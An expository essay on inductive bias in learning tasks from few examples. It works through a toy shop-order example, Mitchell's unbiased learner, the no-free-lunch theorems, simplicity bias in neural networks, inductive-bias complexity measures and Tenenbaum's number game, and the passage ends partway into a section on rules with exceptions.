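# Inductive bias in learning a task from a few examples

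## Why a few examples cannot settle what the task is

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the evidence equally well. Every learner that generalizes beyond its examples has some, whether it is a child, a statistician or a neural network. The term comes from machine learning, but David Hume described the underlying problem in the eighteenth century. He argued that past observations do not logically guarantee anything about the next one, so anyone who expects a pattern to continue is relying on something besides the observations.

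A single example can fit more than one task. Honovich, Shaham and colleagues (2022), in *Instruction Induction*, asked language models to describe a task in words after seeing a few examples of it. Suppose the only example has the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The task could be to list the words containing the letter T, or to list the three-letter words. On "Pour the water out", the first rule gives "the, water, out" and the second gives "the, out". Because the example fits both rules, any confidence that one of them is right must come from something other than the example.

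A *task* is the full mapping from inputs to correct outputs that the person setting it has in mind. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) stress that people define tasks and that tasks are not inherent in the data. The *specification* is everything the learner receives about the task, including its examples and any description. A *hypothesis* is a candidate for the task, and it gives an output for every possible input, including those that no example covers. A task is *underspecified* when two or more hypotheses fit the specification but disagree on some new input. A *disambiguating example* is an input on which two such hypotheses disagree, like the sentence about the water.

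*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) describes the same problem in photographs. Cars mostly appear in cities and birds in nature, so a network can label most pictures correctly by recognising either the object or the background. A labelled picture of a bird in a street would show which of the two the labels refer to. If the training set has no such picture, the knowledge that the labels refer to objects has to come from somewhere else.

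A *prior* is an inductive bias expressed as a probability for each hypothesis before the learner sees the examples. A *rich prior* is one shaped by a lot of earlier experience, such as a person's life or a model's pretraining. *Pretraining* means training a model on a large, general body of data before it is given the task. *Training from scratch* starts from random initial weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the bias comes only from the network's design and training method. *Fine-tuning* is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights, usually on a much smaller dataset. *In-context learning* is adapting to examples in the model's input without changing its weights.

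### Sixteen possible orders

A case small enough to count shows how large the gap is between examples and task. An online shop ships some orders at once and holds the others for a check. It records four yes/no features of each order: whether the customer has bought before, whether the order is a gift, whether the billing address is abroad, and whether the delivery address is abroad. A new employee has to learn the shop's practice from six past orders.

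| Returning customer | Gift | Billed abroad | Delivered abroad | Ship at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | yes | no | no |
| no | no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |

Four yes/no features allow 2⁴ = 16 different orders. A hypothesis labels each order "ship" or "hold", so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible hypotheses. Each new labelled order rules out exactly half of the remaining hypotheses, so 1,024 remain after six labelled orders.

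Any order that is not in the table is shipped under exactly 512 of the 1,024 remaining labellings and held under the other 512. The split is even because each remaining labelling has a counterpart that differs from it only on that order, and so also fits the table. As long as every remaining labelling is still a candidate, the employee has learned nothing from the six examples about whether to ship a seventh order.

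*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general form of this count. With n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m examples, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the examples, and at any unseen input exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them give each possible output. In a more realistic case, twenty yes/no features allow 1,048,576 inputs, and a thousand examples would still leave 2 to the power of 1,047,576 labellings that fit.

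Suppose the manager adds one sentence saying that the answer depends on at most two of the four features. Two labellings ignore every feature (always ship, never ship). Eight depend on a single feature, since each of the four can count for or against shipping. The four features form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which can be labelled in sixteen ways. Two of these sixteen labellings are constant and four use only one feature, leaving ten that depend on both. The six pairs therefore give 60 labellings, which brings the total to 70.

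The manager's sentence reduces the employee's uncertainty from 16 bits to about 6.1, where one bit is the information in one yes/no answer. That is as much information as nearly ten labelled orders would give, and more than the whole table gives. The sentence and six labelled orders together still do not guarantee an answer, because six labels can form only 64 patterns. Whichever six orders the employee sees, at least two of the 70 labellings the sentence allows must agree on all of them.

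Exactly two of the candidate rules fit the table above: "ship if the customer has bought before" and "ship if the billing and delivery addresses are both at home or both abroad". They disagree on eight of the ten orders that the table leaves out, for example on a returning customer who pays from home and wants delivery abroad. Since both rules fit the table, an employee would have to choose between them on other grounds, such as past experience. One who has dealt with stolen credit cards would probably choose the rule about matching addresses, and one who has worked on loyalty schemes would probably choose the rule about returning customers.

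### Mitchell's unbiased learner

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, drew the general conclusion from this kind of count. He uses "bias" neutrally to mean any basis, "other than strict consistency with the instances", for choosing one generalisation over another, as quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey of work on choosing biases.

Mitchell imagines a learner with no basis for preferring one labelling over another except consistency with the examples. It starts with every possible labelling, drops those that contradict an example, and treats the rest equally. It can repeat the label of any order in the table, but for any other order, half the remaining labellings give one label and half give the other, so it has no basis for choosing. More examples do not help with unseen orders. Even after fifteen of the sixteen orders, two labellings remain, and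 they differ on the sixteenth. An unbiased learner is therefore only a lookup table, and Mitchell's point was that researchers should choose and examine their learners' biases instead of trying to remove them.

A bias can enter by restriction, when the learner considers only some hypotheses, or by preference, when it considers all of them but ranks them. Restriction raises the question of which hypotheses to allow. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a task whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The examples are 4 → 4, 8 → 8 and 11 → 11, and almost everyone expects 0 → 0. But the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken modulo 19, fits the same three examples and gives 0 → 9.

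Family size alone cannot justify preferring the straight line to the odd cubic. There are only 361 straight lines in this setting, compared with 130,321 cubic formulas, which would seem to make a straight-line fit more impressive. But Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of exactly 361 functions that contains their odd cubic. This family looks contrived, but the three examples give no reason to consider it more contrived than the straight lines. Appeals to short descriptions (a simplicity bias) have the same problem because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, what counts as simple depends on the language of description, so the choice of language is part of the bias.

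### The no-free-lunch theorem

Mitchell's learner is an extreme case, but Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed a sense in which no real learning method is better than the others regardless of the task. This is one of the "no free lunch" results.

Every learner has an average error rate of 50% on inputs outside its training set when the average is taken over all possible yes/no tasks, with each task weighted equally. This holds for any set of training inputs that leaves some inputs out.

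In the shop example, any method the employee uses produces ten guesses, one for each unseen order. Of the 1,024 labellings that fit the table, one matches all ten guesses, ten differ from them in one place, 252 differ in five places, and one differs everywhere. The average across all the labellings is five mistakes out of ten. A method that makes different guesses gets different labellings right, but the same number of them. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) work through a smaller case, with eight kinds of oatmeal, six of them already labelled tasty or not. Four labellings remain possible, and any learner is right about both unseen kinds in one of them, about one kind in two of them, and about neither in the last.

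Cross-validation is a standard way to choose between learning methods. It hides part of the examples, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the method that does best on the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the method that does worst. Wolpert proved that, counted over all tasks, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as often as it does worse.

This result depends on several conditions. Wolpert counts only inputs outside the training set and scores each answer as right or wrong. In a working-paper version, Wolpert notes that under other ways of scoring, such as squared error, some learners have an advantage before anything is known about the task. The learner must also be a fixed rule from data to conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard methods don't meet this condition because they need a second input from the user, a model or class of hypotheses,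 and that it is fair to judge such a method by how well it does relative to the class it is given. The manager's sentence about two features is an input of this kind.

The most criticized condition is the equal weighting of all tasks. People don't encounter tasks drawn at random from the full list. If they did, the label of an unseen input would be a coin flip whatever the earlier examples were, so learning would be impossible and all learners would do equally badly. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure how much real data departs from this assumption. They count a list of labels as structured if a short computer program can produce it. Among all yes/no lists of a given length, at most 1 in 512 has a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the list. Yet they compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried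 by far more than ten bits, and those datasets came from largely unrelated subjects.

The fact that real tasks are not uniformly distributed counts against the view that, by the No Free Lunch theorem, all methods are equally good in practice. Wolpert does not hold that view. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) calls the uniform distribution a tool for proofs and says explicitly that he is not recommending it as a belief about the world. He argues that a learner's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the tasks it meets. The unevenness of real tasks does not by itself favour any particular learner, since for every uneven distribution that suits one method there is another that suits its rival.

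Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert still needs to justify giving the uniform case any special status, and they seem right. They also show that little of the argument depends on it. Even without averaging, a weaker result holds, which is that any learner that works from data alone does badly on some task where another learner does well. This is enough to show that every such learner has an inductive bias and that the bias hurts its performance on some task.

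Experience alone cannot supply the bias, even though a person has solved thousands of tasks before meeting a new one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to whole tasks. If each past task is treated as a single example and the next task as the unseen input, every possible next task is consistent with the past ones. They illustrate this with evolution. Each creature in a population is born with some function from inputs to outputs, and every day a test kills those that answer wrongly. If the first generation contains all functions equally, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. So a rich prior can come from experience only if the learner that gathered the experience already favored some functions over others, as evolution, brains and neural networks presumably all did.

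### Where the prior enters

Bayes' rule makes the division of labour between examples and bias exact. Write h for a hypothesis and D for the labelled examples. Then

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

P(h) is the prior. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of getting these labels if h is the task. P(h | D) is the posterior, the probability of h given the examples. P(D) is the sum of P(D | h) × P(h) over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

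If labels are always correct, the likelihood is 1 for a hypothesis that fits every example and 0 for one that does not. The examples can therefore only eliminate hypotheses, and the posterior odds among the survivors equal their prior odds. Suppose the new employee considers any given one-feature rule ten times as probable as any given two-feature rule. The table leaves the returning-customer rule and the matching-address rule, so the odds between them stay at ten to one, and the employee is about 91% confident that a returning customer with mismatched addresses should get the parcel at once. A colleague with the opposite prior odds would be about 91% confident of the reverse after seeing the same six orders. With a uniform prior over all 65,536 labellings, the probability is 50%, as with Mitchell's unbiased learner.

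If the records contain no errors, a single disambiguating example settles the disagreement between the two employees. If one label in ten is wrong, an order that fits only the matching-address rule multiplies the odds in that rule's favour by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). The employee who began at ten to one for returning customers moves to ten to nine, still slightly favouring that rule, and clearly changes their mind only after a second such order. But no number of examples can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, which is the formal difference between a restriction and a preference.

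Hypotheses that fit the examples can also differ in likelihood. If a teacher picks examples only from the cases to which a rule applies, the examples make narrower rules more probable relative to broader ones, an effect psychologists call the size principle. But with plain labelled inputs, only the prior, P(h), can make one fitting hypothesis more probable than another.

Few learners carry out this sum. A neural network trained on the table ends up with a labelling of all sixteen orders, though nobody has written a list of probabilities into it. The prior is a way to describe the network's behaviour. If many such networks are trained from different random starting weights, the frequency of each labelling shows which hypotheses the design and training method favour.

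### Well-chosen examples

So far nobody has picked the examples, but a sensible teacher would. In the shop, four well-chosen orders can identify the rule, which the six in the table could not. Suppose the manager shows two orders from returning customers, one with none of the other three features and one with all of them, and labels both "ship". The manager then shows two orders from new customers, again one with none and one with all, and labels both "hold". Billing and delivery addresses match in all four orders but the labels differ, so the matching-address rule is wrong. Every other rival among the 70 fails in a similar way, leaving only the returning-customer rule.

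The four orders are enough because the manager and employee both assume that at most two features matter. Without that assumption, the same four orders leave 4,096 possible labellings. Choosing the orders carefully would not help, because each labelled order rules out exactly half of the remaining labellings, so the manager would have to label all sixteen orders.

The best evidence that examples do suffice in practice comes from Honovich and colleagues, who used the coffee sentence to raise the problem. They report that five demonstrations typically resolve the ambiguity in their set of 24 tasks, even though they drew most of the demonstrations at random. For each task, they also had five annotators read five demonstrations and write down what they thought the task was. At least four of the five got it right in all but one task. The exception was choosing the larger of two animals, where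 only two did, perhaps because the larger animal is usually also the stronger and more dangerous one.

So the objection is correct about these tasks, which include giving a word's first letter, making a noun plural, adding two numbers, translating into Spanish and judging whether a film review is positive. English speakers with some schooling already have a name for nearly every one. The researchers who chose the tasks and the annotators who guessed them had in mind much the same short list of things that anyone might plausibly want done to a word or a sentence, and five demonstrations only had to be enough to identify one item on that list. They did not have to rule out "make the noun plural unless it has seven letters", because nobody in the study would have thought of it. Honovich and colleagues expect more trouble with complicated tasks, such as recovering a detailed set of annotation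 guidelines. For those tasks, the list of possibilities is longer and people share less of it.

Even on simple tasks, the agreement is less exact than it appears. InstructGPT, the strongest model in the study, described the plural task in 24% of cases as adding an "s" to the end of each word. That rule works for "cat" but not for "life", whose plural is "lives".

A teacher can choose examples to rule out only the rival interpretations of the task that she thinks of. She can guess most of a human learner's interpretations, because they would occur to her too, but she may not be able to guess a machine's. Teney and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of questions about pictures while pushing them to rely on different features. Three of the networks gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, though each relied on different parts of the image. Teney and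 colleagues describe each of the three as a different understanding of the task, possibly one that no person could make sense of. A teacher who checked only the networks' answers on that data could hardly have told them apart.

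## What an untrained network brings to a small training set

A network trained from scratch has not been trained on any earlier data. If it does well on new inputs, its design and training method must have supplied what the examples left out.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a way to measure how much is missing. They start from a very large space of hypotheses, treat them all as equally probable, and discard those that don't fit the training data. The *inductive bias complexity* of the task is then

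I = −log₂ P(a hypothesis generalises | it fits the training data)

where a hypothesis generalises if its error rate on test inputs stays below a chosen threshold. If half of the fitting hypotheses generalise, the learner is one bit short. If one in a million does, it is about twenty bits short.

In the shop example, 1,024 labellings fit the six orders in the table and only one is right, so the new employee needs 10 more bits of information, one for each unseen order. A looser threshold lowers this number. If the manager accepts up to one mistake among the ten unseen orders, eleven labellings are good enough and the employee needs about 6.5 bits. The number also depends on which hypotheses the employee starts with. Once the manager has said that at most two features matter, only two rules fit the table, and the employee needs just one more bit.

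### Reading a prior off random networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured the prior that a network's design implies. They used Boolean functions, which take yes/no inputs and give a yes/no output, like the shop's labellings but with seven features instead of four. Seven features allow 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

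Their network had ten layers of 40 units, enough to express any of these functions. They gave it random weights 100 million times, without training, and recorded which function it computed each time. The frequency of a function in this sample is its prior probability for that network.

They also needed a score for how complex each function is. Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function, would be ideal, but no general method can compute it. Instead, they wrote each function's 128 answers as a string of zeros and ones and applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and counts its distinct sub-patterns. A string of 128 zeros scores 7, and the highest score among 100 million random strings was 179. Simple functions were far more common in the sample than complex ones, and the probability fell roughly exponentially as the score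 rose.

Several earlier studies had found this simplicity bias but could not change it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their success on new inputs. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in networks that used the tanh activation function, an S-shaped curve that each unit applies to its input. When the random starting weights of such a network are spread widely enough, it enters a chaotic regime, in which even similar inputs produce unrelated outputs, and simple functions lose part of their advantage. The researchers compared starting weights with a standard deviation of 1, which give a prior much like that of ordinary networks, to weights with a standard deviation of 8.

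For each target function, they trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got every training label right, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. Since 2⁶⁴ functions fit the training labels, a learner needs another 64 bits of information to identify the target function, by Boopathy and colleagues' measure.

Networks with the ordinary bias made far fewer mistakes on simple targets than those with the weakened bias. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. An unbiased learner, which picked at random among all the functions that fit the training examples, did no better than chance on any target. The function that training produced most often was usually simpler than the target with the ordinary bias and more complex with the weakened bias.

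The bias can even disappear. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, shows that as the depth of such a network and the spread of its weights grow without limit, every function becomes equally probable, which would make the network Mitchell's unbiased learner.

### Which simple rules a network finds

The way the researchers produced their targets weakens the comparison. To get functions with a range of scores, they took strings with a given number of ones and shuffled them. As they note, this favours simple functions that give nearly every input the same label. A network could do well on such targets just by tending to give the same answer for every input.

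The 2023 version therefore includes targets that are more balanced, and these give a better idea of what "simple" means for a network. One set of experiments used five features, which makes 32 possible inputs, and the networks trained on 16 of them. One target was the pattern 0011 repeated eight times. With the inputs in numerical order, this is the rule "answer with the value of the fourth feature". Another was 1001 repeated eight times, which is the rule "answer yes if the fourth and fifth features match". These have the same form as the shop's returning-customer and matching-address rules.

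Both patterns are simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure, but with the ordinary bias the network learned the single-feature rule well and the matching rule less well. The matching rule also never appeared in 100 million random networks. A network of this kind trained on the shop's six orders would therefore probably learn the returning-customer rule, because it would start without prior information about stolen credit cards that could favour the other rule.

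A third target was parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of "yes" features is even or odd, so changing any one feature changes the answer. The network did worse than random guessing on parity, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that there must be some targets like this. With more training examples (100 of the 128 possible inputs with seven features), the network learned both parity and the matching rule.

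### How strong the bias has to be

The network with the weakened bias still heavily favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough because there are so many complex functions.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions. There are therefore about 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20. If the prior probability of each function is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, each of the more complex functions is 2⁸⁰ times less probable, so the two groups have about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this balance in the network with the ordinary bias, which was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

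With a slightly weaker bias, a learner would mostly produce complex functions. Suppose the probability of a function falls as 2 to the power of −0.9K, where K is its complexity. Each function of complexity 20 is still 2⁷² times as probable as one of complexity 100, but there are 2⁸⁰ times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they are 256 times as probable.

A function unrelated to the target has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of getting all 64 labels right. In an unbiased learner, the functions that do so by luck have a total prior probability of about 2⁻⁶⁴, while the target has only 2⁻¹²⁸, so together they outweigh it by a factor of 2⁶⁴. With a prior close to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is a function's complexity, a target of complexity 30 has a probability of around 2⁻³⁰, far more than all the lucky functions together. Most of the other functions that remain likely nearly agree with the target, so they make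 few mistakes. A target whose complexity is well above 64 has no such advantage, which fits the poor results on complex targets.

A strong simplicity bias also makes complex functions hard to find, even when one of them is right. Mingard and colleagues could not test this properly because they found no way to make the bias in their networks much stronger.

They also tried imposing a hard limit, discarding every learned function above a chosen complexity. With 100 training examples, all the learners did best when the limit equalled the complexity of the target function. As the limit rose beyond that, the unbiased learner's error rate climbed steadily, but the error rate of the network with the ordinary bias hardly changed, because the network already gave complex functions very little weight.

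### What training adds

So far the prior comes from untrained networks, and training could add its own bias. To check, Mingard and colleagues used Bayes' rule to predict which functions training would find. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − e)ᵐ, so one that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs fits 64 examples about once in 850 tries. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the level's prior probability by the probability that its most accurate functions would fit the training examples.

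The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that the trained networks learned, for both the ordinary and the weakened bias and for training sets of different sizes. So in this setting, training seems to select among the functions that fit the training data roughly in proportion to their prior probability, and most of the useful bias is present before training. The researchers do not claim that this holds for every difference between networks, and they expect the training method to affect performance on large datasets, where networks learn useful features of their inputs.

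The same approach gives a rough upper limit on error. Let P(S) be the probability that a network with random weights labels the whole training set correctly before any training. With m examples, the expected error rate after training is at most about ln(1/P(S))/m. For an unbiased learner with 64 examples, P(S) is 2⁻⁶⁴ and the limit is 69%, which is useless because guessing gives 50%. A bias that suits the task makes P(S) larger, which lowers the limit. If one random network in a thousand fitted the 64 examples, the limit would be about 11%.

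Mingard and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures, using 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Networks made more mistakes on new pictures as the spread of their starting weights increased. When the researchers replaced a quarter or half of the digit labels with random ones, making the target more complex, the ordinary bias helped less. This evidence is weaker than the Boolean results because the space of functions on pictures is too large for the researchers to calculate which functions training should find. They rely instead on the resemblance to the Boolean results.

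### The bill for real benchmarks

Boopathy and colleagues estimated the missing information for several standard tests of machine learning. Their figures are about 10⁴¹ bits for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and about 10¹⁴⁵ bits for a task based on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. In the Omniglot task, the learner sees one example of each of twenty characters and has to say which of the twenty a new image shows.

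These figures come from a formula. Boopathy and colleagues describe each hypothesis as a sum of waves over the space of inputs, much as one can describe a sound as a sum of pure tones, and they leave out waves too fine to matter for the task. If there are d classes and E permitted waves, a hypothesis has 2d²E adjustable coefficients. Each training example fixes d of them, so n examples leave 2d²E − nd free. The total is approximately

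I ≈ (2d²E − nd) × B

where B is the number of bits needed to set each free coefficient accurately enough. B depends only on logarithms of quantities such as the permitted error, so the first factor dominates.

Within that factor, almost everything depends on E, which grows exponentially with the *intrinsic dimension* of the inputs. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways the inputs vary, which is usually much smaller than the number of pixels. If each dimension multiplied the number of waves by ten, inputs with ten dimensions would need 10¹⁰ waves and those with forty would need 10⁴⁰.

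| Change to the task | Effect on the estimated total |
|---|---|
| More intrinsic dimensions in the inputs | Exponential increase |
| Finer detail along each dimension | Polynomial increase |
| More classes | Roughly quadratic increase |
| Lower permitted error | Logarithmic increase |
| More training examples | Roughly linear decrease, tiny relative to the total |

The Omniglot figure is so large because Boopathy and colleagues treat all twenty labelled images together as one input and a classifier for new images as the output. The characters are much simpler than photographs, but a set of twenty can vary in many more ways than a single picture can.

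Examples make little difference because each one fixes only d coefficients. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.3 million photographs, so it fixes about 1.3 billion coefficients, which is negligible next to a total of 10⁴¹ bits. More examples also reduce B slightly, because a new input then lies closer to one with a known label. But in a space with m dimensions, halving that distance takes 2ᵐ times as many examples, or about a trillion times as many when m is 40.

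Boopathy and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that an example only constrains a function near one point, whereas an inductive bias can constrain it everywhere. In a larger version of the shop with twenty yes/no features, a learner that considers every labelling needs about a million bits to identify the right one, and a thousand labelled orders supply only a thousand of them. The assumption that the answer depends on at most two of the features leaves only 1,942 labellings, so it supplies all but 11 of the bits.

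Boopathy and colleagues point out that their totals, in bits, are much larger than the size of any practical model. A network can still supply that many bits because they measure how much of the hypothesis space the learner has to rule out, not the length of a description, and a short statement can rule out nearly all of the space. The totals are so large because the space contains every function that is not too finely detailed, and hardly any of these functions would be useful.

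For the same reason, the totals are a poor guide to what separates a good model from a bad one. Boopathy and colleagues credit a simple linear classifier with 2.06 × 10⁴¹ bits on ImageNet and the best model in their comparison, a large vision transformer, with 2.46 × 10⁴¹. The linear classifier therefore has 84% of the transformer's total. They calculate these figures by putting each model's test error into the formula, so the error rates are the only information about the models in the comparison.

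The absolute numbers are not very reliable, because the formula starts from an upper bound on the missing information and then approximates it, for example by treating each class as a sphere with the data spread evenly over it. The researchers say they designed the measure to capture trends rather than to be precise. The trend with dimension is the most useful result, since it follows from how quickly the number of possible functions grows.

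### Measuring against a smaller space

In *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024) define the missing information relative to a user-chosen probability distribution over hypotheses. This distribution could cover all the functions that a general neural network can learn, or only those learnable by convolutional networks, a design for images that looks for the same features in every part of a picture. Convolutional networks already have a suitable bias for photographs, so less information is missing if one starts from them.

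The earlier shop example shows the effect on a small scale. The first employee gave ten-to-one odds to the returning-customer rule over the matching-address rule. After seeing the table, this employee is only 0.14 bits short if the returning-customer rule is right, but 3.5 bits short if the matching-address rule is right. Someone who considered the two rules equally likely would be 1 bit short either way.

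The 2024 method also replaces the upper bound with sampling. The researchers draw many hypotheses that fit the training data, either by training networks from random starting weights or by using a faster mathematical shortcut, and record each one's test error. In a large space, perhaps none of the samples will be accurate enough to count as generalising, so they fit a curve with three adjustable parameters to the observed errors and use it to estimate how rare a sufficiently accurate hypothesis would be.

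With this method, Boopathy and colleagues again find that tasks with higher-dimensional inputs need more inductive bias. They also find that neural networks have far more of it than other flexible kinds of model, which agrees with the Boolean experiments. The method is still less exact than the paper's title suggests. If no sampled hypothesis comes near the required accuracy, the result depends on the shape of the fitted curve where there is no data. But the method measures something more useful than the 2023 measure did, because the starting point can be a kind of model that someone might use.

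### A universal bias

All of these measurements assume a hypothesis space or a measure of simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a general theory of learning has to justify that choice, and that only one known approach does. A learner's first bias cannot come from experience, so they look for one that would work for any data a computer could predict, and they arrive at a preference for short programs.

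The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. If a computer runs a program whose bits are random coin flips, a particular 100-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so data that a short program can produce are much more probable than data that need a long one. *Solomonoff induction* uses these probabilities as its prior and updates them by Bayes' rule.

A learner can be scored by adding up −log₂ of the probability it gave to each outcome that occurred, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Over any sequence of data, however long, Solomonoff induction scores at most about 100 bits worse than any predictor that a 100-bit program can describe. But no computer can carry it out, because that would require determining which of all possible programs eventually produce an output.

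Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity depends on the language of description. They propose instead measuring how easily a learner can reach a piece of information from what it already has, and they call this starting point the learner's *information vantage point*. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with an internet connection can get it with a one-line command. An untrained network's vantage point may contain little more than basic computing operations, while a pretrained network's can include the training data or the weights learned from it. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a predictor can beat Solomonoff induction from a given vantage point by more than a small constant only if the predictor's code contains information about the data that the vantage point lacks.

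This is a good account of why learners with different experience should have different priors, but it helps much less when there are only a few examples. Someone who guesses the ten unseen orders in the shop by tossing a coin loses only 10 bits in total, so a guarantee of doing at most 30 bits worse than the right 30-bit rule is useless. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, on sequences of any fixed length, a universal prior can be made to favour anything by choosing the right computer. With little data, the results depend almost entirely on the choice of vantage point. Their case is strongest for systems that have to learn many unrelated things from a lot of data, where nobody could build in a suitable bias for each.

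Ebtekar and colleagues are cautious about how far real networks fit the theory. They cite the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured, and a proof that random weights in a wide network disproportionately often produce functions that a much narrower network could also compute. A narrow network is a kind of short description, but not the same as a short program. The researchers say it remains to be seen whether the bias extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods. Other work links the size of a network's weights to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function, but they note that nobody has established whether ordinary training keeps that measure of weight size low.

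A network's design evidently makes some short programs much easier to reach than others, at least when examples are few. Parity can be programmed in a line or two, yet the network trained on 16 of 32 inputs did worse than chance. The matching rule is just as easy to program, but random networks never produced it. In the 2023 version of their paper, Mingard and colleagues leave open whether the resemblance between their networks and Solomonoff induction is superficial or profound.

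## What people bring to a new rule or a new game

The untrained networks in the Boolean experiments were biased toward some rules only because of their design. People learning a new rule also know many earlier ones, and a guessing game with numbers shows how much this knowledge adds to what they learn from a few examples.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) told eight people to imagine a computer program that uses a simple rule to accept some of the numbers up to 100 and reject the rest. He showed them one or four numbers that the program accepts, but none that it rejects, and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 others.

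After seeing only 16 as an example, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings. They rated 8 a little above 9 and 6, and 17 above 87, so both arithmetic and closeness to 16 affected the ratings. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly all their ratings were close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for other numbers. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, where no familiar rule fits, the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples, dropping below one half about two or three steps beyond the smallest and largest.

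"Even numbers" and "numbers under 80" also fit 16, 8, 2 and 64, so the examples alone do not explain why people settled on powers of two. Tenenbaum explains it with a Bayesian model that has 5,083 hypotheses. Of these, 5,050 are intervals, such as "from 10 to 20", and 33 are arithmetical rules, such as odd numbers, primes, squares, multiples or powers of a small number, and numbers ending in a given digit. Half the prior probability is split equally among the arithmetical rules. The other half goes to the intervals, with more for medium-sized ones than for very short or very long ones.

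The model predicts whether the program accepts a new number by adding the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include that number, a method called *hypothesis averaging*. In Gureckis Lab's *Bayesian Number Game*, an online version of the model, the leading hypotheses after the single example 16 are powers of four (33%), powers of two (16%), squares (10%), numbers ending in 6 (10%), multiples of eight (8%), multiples of four (4%) and even numbers (2%). Five of these seven rules include the number 4, which gives 4 a probability of 65%, and a few intervals raise it to 67%. Only two of the rules include the number 6, which has a total probability of 15%.

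### The size principle

The model becomes confident after four examples because of how it calculates the likelihood. Suppose the program picks each example at random from the numbers it accepts. If a rule h accepts |h| numbers, each of them has a 1 in |h| chance of being the next example. For a set X of n examples, the likelihood is therefore

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ if h accepts every example, and 0 otherwise

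There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, excluding 1. A program that accepts powers of two is therefore 50/6, or about 8.3, times as likely to produce 16 as one that accepts even numbers. Each further power of two multiplies the odds in favor of the powers-of-two program by about 8.3.

| Examples so far | Likelihood ratio, "powers of two" to "even numbers" |
|---|---|
| 16 | 8 to 1 |
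| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,823 to 1 |

If the rule were "even numbers", four random examples would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries, so getting them by coincidence is very unlikely. This reasoning is called the size principle.

When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, the best hypotheses are nearly the same size. "From 16 to 23" covers eight numbers and "from 15 to 23" covers nine, so the four examples favour the shorter interval by only 1.6 to 1. Many similar intervals remain plausible, and averaging over them produces the gradual slope in people's ratings.

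Tenenbaum compared the full model with two simpler ones. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings. A version without the size principle accounted for 74%, because it fit the ratings well after one example but its predictions did not become sharper after four. A version that kept the size principle but always chose the smallest fitting hypothesis accounted for 47%. When the only example is 16, that hypothesis is the interval that contains only 16.

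The same pattern appeared when people learned made-up words from photographs. After one picture of a "blicket", people extended the word loosely to similar things. After three pictures of dalmatians, all called blickets, they mostly took the word to mean dalmatians.

### Rules with exceptions, and "grue"

The size principle also favours some very strange rules. "Powers of two except 32" fits the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 and covers only five numbers, while "powers of two" covers six. The examples are therefore (6/5)⁴, or about 2, times as likely under the stranger rule. "Powers of two except 32 and 4" covers exactly the four examples, which makes them about 5 times as likely as under "powers of two". Tenenbaum mentions this rule as logically possible but psychologically implausible. His model excludes it, so its prior probability is zero.

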